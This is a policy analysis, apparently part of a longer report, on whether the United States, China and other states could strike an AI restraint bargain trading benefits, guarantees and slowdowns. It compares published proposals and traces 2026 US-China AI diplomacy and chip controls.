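Because of this danger, a modest benefit now can be worth more than a large one later. If the leader has a 20 per cent chance each year of becoming strong enough to ignore its promises, and would then ignore them, a promise of 100 in five years is worth only about 33 today, so a laggard should prefer 40 now. Some early benefits, such as a vaccination campaign or repairs to a power grid's software, would also remain even if the leader won. The leader will object that a laggard has less reason to comply once it has been paid. The parties could compromise on a large irrevocable benefit at the start, followed by smaller instalments that stop if the laggard cheats.

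The laggard should also negotiate early. *International Security Applications* notes that leading states would much prefer to keep their advantage and promise only that their AI will not threaten anyone's security. By the time a new technology put that promise in doubt, the laggard would be far behind and have little left to bargain with. It may therefore do better to use its current military and economic strength to demand shared models or a veto.

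### Can anyone bind an overwhelming winner?

On the pessimistic view, no agreement can bind a state that no longer needs anything from the others and has nothing to fear from them. *Demonstrating Restraint* largely accepts this for the hardest case, in which a rival is sure that the United States will gain decisive power and wants to use it. The devices it discusses would probably not reassure such a rival completely, although several of them together, with technical breakthroughs, might make the promise credible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses commitments AI systems might make to one another, but considers a world in which none of them has a decisive advantage.

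Others doubt that anyone will win so completely. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to be confident of stopping almost all of the rival's warheads, since even a few could destroy several cities. *Demonstrating Restraint* says it is not at all clear that this will be possible. The leader might also move far ahead in software while still depending on other countries for chip equipment, minerals and customers. Hostages, trade penalties and the threat to restart would then keep much of their effect. Wagman argues that the United States and China do not have to trust each other as long as cheating can be detected and would hurt the cheater enough.

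On this view, an incomplete guarantee can still be useful. Suppose a laggard sees a 30 per cent chance that the leader will gain overwhelming power, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then break its promises. The laggard's risk of betrayal is 12 per cent. If imperfect guarantees halve the chance of broken promises, the risk falls to 6 per cent, which might be low enough for the laggard to accept the bargain. If the laggard was instead certain that the leader would gain overwhelming power and then break its promises, the same guarantees would still leave a 50 per cent risk of betrayal.

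How fast a lead grows also affects the temptation to cheat. In the same model from *International Security Applications*, if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and the first side to break the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that follows, an 11 per cent risk of catastrophe is enough to deter it. If faster progress raises that chance to 95 per cent, the risk has to be about 30 per cent.

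The pessimists are probably right that promises won't bind a winner that has already become overwhelmingly powerful, but the optimists have the better case that ordinary guarantees can work in the years before that. Nobody knows how many years there will be. The guarantees are worth having while they work, and the laggard should set its price according to how long it expects that to be. If the leader has a 5 per cent chance each year of escaping its promises, a promised payment of 100 in five years is worth about 77 today. If the chance is 50 per cent, the payment is worth about 3, and a laggard that expects such rapid progress will want nearly all of its payment in advance.

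## Would the United States, China and other states accept a grand bargain on AI?

A grand bargain on AI is a package in which many states accept limits on AI in return for benefits, security assurances and a say in decisions. Most states without a frontier developer would probably accept one, since they would gain access to the technology and give up little. The United States and China are unlikely to accept any of the main published versions soon, because the American government refuses to be bound and the Chinese government does not want to stay behind in return for payment.

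### Four packages

Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the windfall clause, proposed "Chips for Peace" in a 2024 Lawfare article. The United States and its allies would promise to regulate frontier AI at home, to share the benefits of safe systems widely (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and to stop non-members from undercutting the first two promises. Their control over the supply of advanced chips would help them keep the third.

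Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described two offers in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that urges the United States to build superintelligence before China does. Countries that are not serious rivals would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that nobody in the American coalition would use it to attack them. In return, they would start no superintelligence project of their own and would accept limits on uses with military value. China would receive the second offer only once the United States was clearly going to win the race. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety rules and help stop the technology from spreading.

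Dario Amodei made a similar proposal in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and build military superiority. It would offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually its adversaries would be so isolated that they would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

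The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a very different package. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have everyone stop, including the leader, possibly for decades. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing models. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

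In a post about countries that refuse to join an AI coalition, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes rewards for members and penalties for refusers. Members could use the coalition's supervised data centres for socially beneficial work. Richer members would help poorer ones with technical assistance and monitoring costs, which weigh more on small economies. Refusers would get no advanced chips and could not sell AI services to members. If a country moved towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware. A member that wanted to leave would first have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own data centres.

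| Package | Who holds back | What they receive | What refusers face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Members regulate frontier AI but can continue it | Benefits of safe AI, especially for states that would miss out | Joint controls, for instance on chips |
| *Situational Awareness* | Other states, and later China; the United States continues | Peaceful uses and a promise of non-aggression | A United States with superintelligence |
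| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Adversaries give up competing; democracies continue | A share of AI's benefits | Isolation, chip controls and a stronger military opponent |
| MIRI's draft | Everyone | Supervised computing, safe applications, help with costs | Sanctions, then sabotage or seizure of hardware |

### Preserving a leader or binding it

Under Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's 2024 proposals, a leader would continue developing AI while others stop in return for benefits. MIRI's proposal would also restrict the leader. O'Keefe's is closer to the first two, because safety regulation would affect how American companies build frontier models without necessarily stopping them.

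Under a bargain that preserves the leader's position, the laggard has to trust the leader a great deal. In the earlier invented example, suppose the weaker side stops and the stronger side carries on alone, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster and otherwise certain to win. The weaker side's expected payoff from a race was −9, so it should be willing to stop for about 14 per cent of the winnings. If it thinks it could get a mutual pause, where its expected payoff was 10, it should hold out for 37.5 per cent. If it also thinks there is only an even chance that the winner will pay, these shares double to about 28 and 75 per cent.

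If the leader also pauses, the laggard does not need a share of the leader's gains as an incentive. In the example, the laggard gains 19 from a mutual pause without any transfer, and as long as it can verify the pause, it does not have to rely on anyone's future generosity. The leader is harder to persuade because it loses 9 by pausing. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal, along with the beneficial AI that nobody would build, possible leaks of secrets to inspectors, and losses for industry and financial markets. They think the United States should accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent risk of extinction intolerable.

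The timing of Aschenbrenner's offer to China is also a problem. If the United States makes the offer before it is clearly winning, China still has a chance in the race and will demand a lot to give it up. If the United States waits until it is clearly winning, China will have a strong incentive to stop but little reason to believe that the United States will keep providing the promised benefits. Aschenbrenner wants the offer partly to prevent a desperate Chinese attempt at sabotage, and that danger is probably greatest while neither government is sure who will win.

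Amodei's 2024 offer also requires any country that takes the benefits to support a strategy of promoting democracy, which China's ruling party would regard as a threat to its survival. The offer might win over a wavering democracy, but the condition makes it harder to accept for China, the rival whose restraint matters most.

### Slowing down without falling behind

Two years later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks much less of China and offers it less. By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. He thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. They can learn more from today's models, he argues, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities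 could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks coordination would provide this time without the United States losing its lead.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. To protect their lead, he supports limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

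How much of its lead the United States would lose in a slowdown depends on how the slowdown affected China's progress. If American developers are seven months ahead, which is close to the ChinaTalk estimate given earlier, and Chinese developers keep their present pace, each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month, and seven months of delay would eliminate it. But Chinese developers advance partly by following American ones. If each month of American delay also held them up by half a month, the lead would last through 14 months of delay, and tighter controls might extend it further. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would use up only about a fifth of the lead even if it did not slow China at all. A mild slowdown would therefore probably reduce the American lead only slightly, but for a slowdown of two years, the upper end of Amodei's range, that would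 be true only if China slowed down as well.

Some writers think China is too far behind in AI for its agreement to matter. The blog post *America First* asks whether the United States could pace AI by itself, since it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, likewise thinks a slowdown need not threaten Western dominance. If they are right, a short slowdown would not require paying China. Scher and colleagues are less confident, and estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese halt that was not enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before developers in a third country caught up.

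The measures that would let the United States slow down without giving up much also rule out the most obvious payments to China. The United States cannot offer China chips, models and research as a reward for restraint while making its own restraint conditional on denying China those same things. Amodei has therefore looked for narrower agreements that need no payment. *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes him as hoping that Trump and Xi would ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. In the same passage, he calls a joint speed limit on AI a longer-term aim and "very difficult" because of the military incentives to keep going.

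A ban on AI-designed biological weapons may be the easiest agreement to sign but the hardest to verify. Either government would give up little by accepting one, since an engineered epidemic could easily spread to its own population. *Silly* objects that nobody could detect a violation before it was too late, and that relying on China to keep such a promise would be national suicide. This is a serious objection for weapons research, because a small team with a few chips and an ordinary laboratory could work unseen. It has less force against a speed limit on frontier training, which needs enormous data centres.

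Other critics think Amodei is too hostile to China. In a letter to a Singaporean newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China will not negotiate with people who call it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He would rather begin with dangers that threaten both sides, since states may agree more easily on what they could lose than on what each should gain. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it.

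Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He argues that a slightly better model would not obviously bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances also matter, and that the United States might not be able to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh them either. If a small lead is worth less than both governments suppose, the prize gap is smaller, and each could accept less compensation for giving up the race.

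### The United States

President Trump has refused both to slow down and to share. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (VOA is the American government's international broadcaster, and SI, for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI.) He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it needed watching. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that he does not want China to share in America's technological lead. Alberto quotes Trump's reply to Amodei's essay as "whoever wins AI wins", which implies a very large prize gap.

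The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises by companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. No court can enforce these promises, and none of them limits what a company may build or gives anything to another country. Auditors could still be useful later, since a restraint agreement would need people inside the companies to confirm that the companies were complying.

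The administration is more willing to spread American AI among friendly states. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export programme in which groups of American companies offer chips, data centres, models and applications together. Federal lenders can help to finance the sales. In its AI Action Plan, published the same day, the government promised such exports to all countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". The programme is meant to win customers before China does, and it does not require buyers to forgo developing their own frontier models. A later government could add that condition and use the programme to deliver the benefits in a package like O'Keefe's.

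American policy could change. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Trump's party lost ground in the midterm elections a month later. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. Still, people who want slower progress at home may not want to pay China for slower progress there.

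A formal bargain would also need Senate approval, which is why Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which advises the American government on AI risks, calls a treaty a "non-starter". He told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that he expects a deadly accident to push the two presidents into a direct agreement instead. But he adds that the United States does not yet have the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped.

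### China

The Chinese government describes AI mainly as a matter of development, to which every country has an equal right. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. In 2024 China sponsored a United Nations resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai.

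China presents itself in these initiatives as a provider of benefits. Accepting American benefits in return for stopping would contradict that role, and would repeat the division between haves and have-nots that many governments disliked in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's talk of equal rights may be partly a way to seek better terms, since it joined that treaty in 1992 as one of five recognised nuclear powers and has been comfortable in the upper tier of an unequal system.

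China rejected Amodei's plan to slow AI within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry attacked his essay, which asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to prevent it from using data centres abroad. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance. The plan explicitly preserves the American lead and offers China nothing for accepting it, so the reaction is weak evidence of how China would respond to better terms.

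China's behaviour over chips is more informative. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, yet the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that they had ordered very few. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, he thought China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind. If he is right, China is accepting slower progress now to depend less on the United States later. It would then also place little value on renting access to an American model, which would make it more dependent. But Bessent is not a neutral source, and Chinese companies may have ordered few of these ageing chips partly because they hope for a better offer.

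Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, concludes that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. He recommends that the United States threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, which would rely more on a penalty than a payment. The threat might work, because the United States could ease existing restrictions at little direct cost. But easing them would also help China race, so the United States would first need to know that China had stopped racing.

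MIRI's draft comes closest to the equality China asks for, since it would give China the same place on the council as the United States. China would still start with fewer chips, and would need large data centres to make good use of the models that remained legal. Publicly, at least, China does not object to the purpose of such an agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for their countries to work together so that AI always remains under human control. However, a promise in those terms would not commit either country to stop training any AI models.

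### Middle powers and poorer states

Other governments mostly ask for computing power, training, money and a say in AI governance. A United Nations advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, belonged to none of seven leading international initiatives on AI governance. It recommended a global fund to give poorer countries access to computing, data and models. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres suggested a target of $3 billion, less than 0.5 per cent of what the largest American technology companies spend on data centres in a year. African governments had already called for an African AI fund of $60 billion at a summit in Kigali in April 2025.

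A government with no frontier programme gives up little by promising not to start one, and in return it could receive cheap access to models, help with electricity and data centres, and a vote on how the agreement worked. A middle power such as India or France has more to lose, because it might one day build frontier models alone or with partners. It would probably ask for a share in decisions as well as access, particularly after the United States suddenly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June.

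Restraining frontier AI depends heavily on the consent of states in the chip supply chain and those that could host large data centres. The MIRI team gives several reasons why other states' participation matters too. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who moved to a country outside the agreement could make a difference. A member could also secretly move its forbidden research to such a country. Companies that expected to lose business to less careful competitors outside the agreement would lobby their governments against joining.

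Buying the consent of 150 governments would not by itself slow frontier AI development, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. Once those two countries have agreed to restraint, giving other states access to AI can keep restricted development from moving there. Until then, offering access mainly helps each of the two powers recruit allies.

Rivalry between the United States and China also makes conditions harder to impose. Suppose American access is worth 10 to a country and Chinese access is worth 7. If only the United States demands a promise not to build frontier models, the country loses 3 by refusing, because it can turn to China. If both demand the promise, it loses 10. For now, the two suppliers are competing to offer easier terms, but they would get much more restraint for the same benefits if they agreed on common conditions, as the nuclear suppliers eventually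 did.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said at the time that they wanted a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A Chinese scholar quoted in the article suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings, to create a better atmosphere.

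In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China published separate accounts of their talks on AI. The Americans called the talks a Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese called them an AI Dialogue, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the wording was otherwise almost identical. Both governments said they would exchange views on "risks and benefits", meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

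The details suggest that benefit-sharing is not on the agenda, despite the word "benefits". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss shared risks, ways of testing advanced models before release, human control and the incident channel. He did not mention access to models, money or limits on development. Experts who spoke to VOA about the incident channel did not expect technological cooperation either. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that September's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations allowed. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

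The United States was meanwhile restricting the kind of access that a benefit-sharing deal might offer. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The rules cover Chinese organisations that rent computing power in overseas data centres because they cannot buy the chips.

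After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that neither government put this in a written statement, and TechRadar reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding is still useful because it might prevent an accidental war, but neither side paid for it or gave up any progress in AI.

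The United States and China exchange concessions in areas other than AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods and a trade truce that lasts until 10 January 2027. The two countries could in principle link such concessions to AI, but they had announced no such link by the start of December. The presidents were expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

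Even a sympathetic proposal for the talks leaves out benefit-sharing. The newsletter Sinocism's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, written with the help of GPT-6 Astra, recommends quarterly meetings on nuclear command systems, biological risks, AI incidents, financial stability and unemployment. It would not require either side to compromise what it sees as its legitimate security, economic or technological interests. This limit is sensible for a first agenda, but a restraint agreement would require such a compromise.

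### Which trades are available

Most states could probably get access to AI in return for a promise not to build frontier models. The United States already has an export programme, China wants to provide similar benefits, and recipients have asked for the technology. The best argument against such a trade is that it would add little restraint, since most recipients would never have built a frontier model anyway. Those that might, such as France or the Emirates, have other suppliers and will resist depending on one. But even the other recipients can help close off places where others could cheat, which makes the trade worthwhile if there is an agreement for that help to protect.

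The United States does not currently seem able to buy China out of the AI race. The best argument for trying is that the United States could offer more than money. It could also relax tariffs and export controls, promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs, and give China secure access to models far better than most Chinese companies have learned to use. Because China's economy is still absorbing existing AI, it might lose little by going without more advanced systems for the next few years. And if China came to believe that it would lose the race anyway, it might accept a fairly small payment.

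China does not seem willing to accept second place in AI in return for a share of the benefits. It has turned down useful American chips to avoid depending on them, and a deal would require it to trust a government that says the winner takes everything. The United States shows no sign of wanting to offer such a deal. A change of mind by only one of them would not be enough, because China would have to accept second place and the United States would have to share enough to make that tolerable.

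A mutual slowdown would avoid both problems, since China would not have to stop alone and the United States would not have to hand over its technology. However, it is also the option the United States rejects most firmly. If that changes, the most likely cause is an accident or a new estimate of the danger, which would make restraint more attractive to both governments even without a payment. Side payments could then help overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by compensating the United States for the part of its lead it gave up, or China for agreeing to a pause that began while it had fewer chips.
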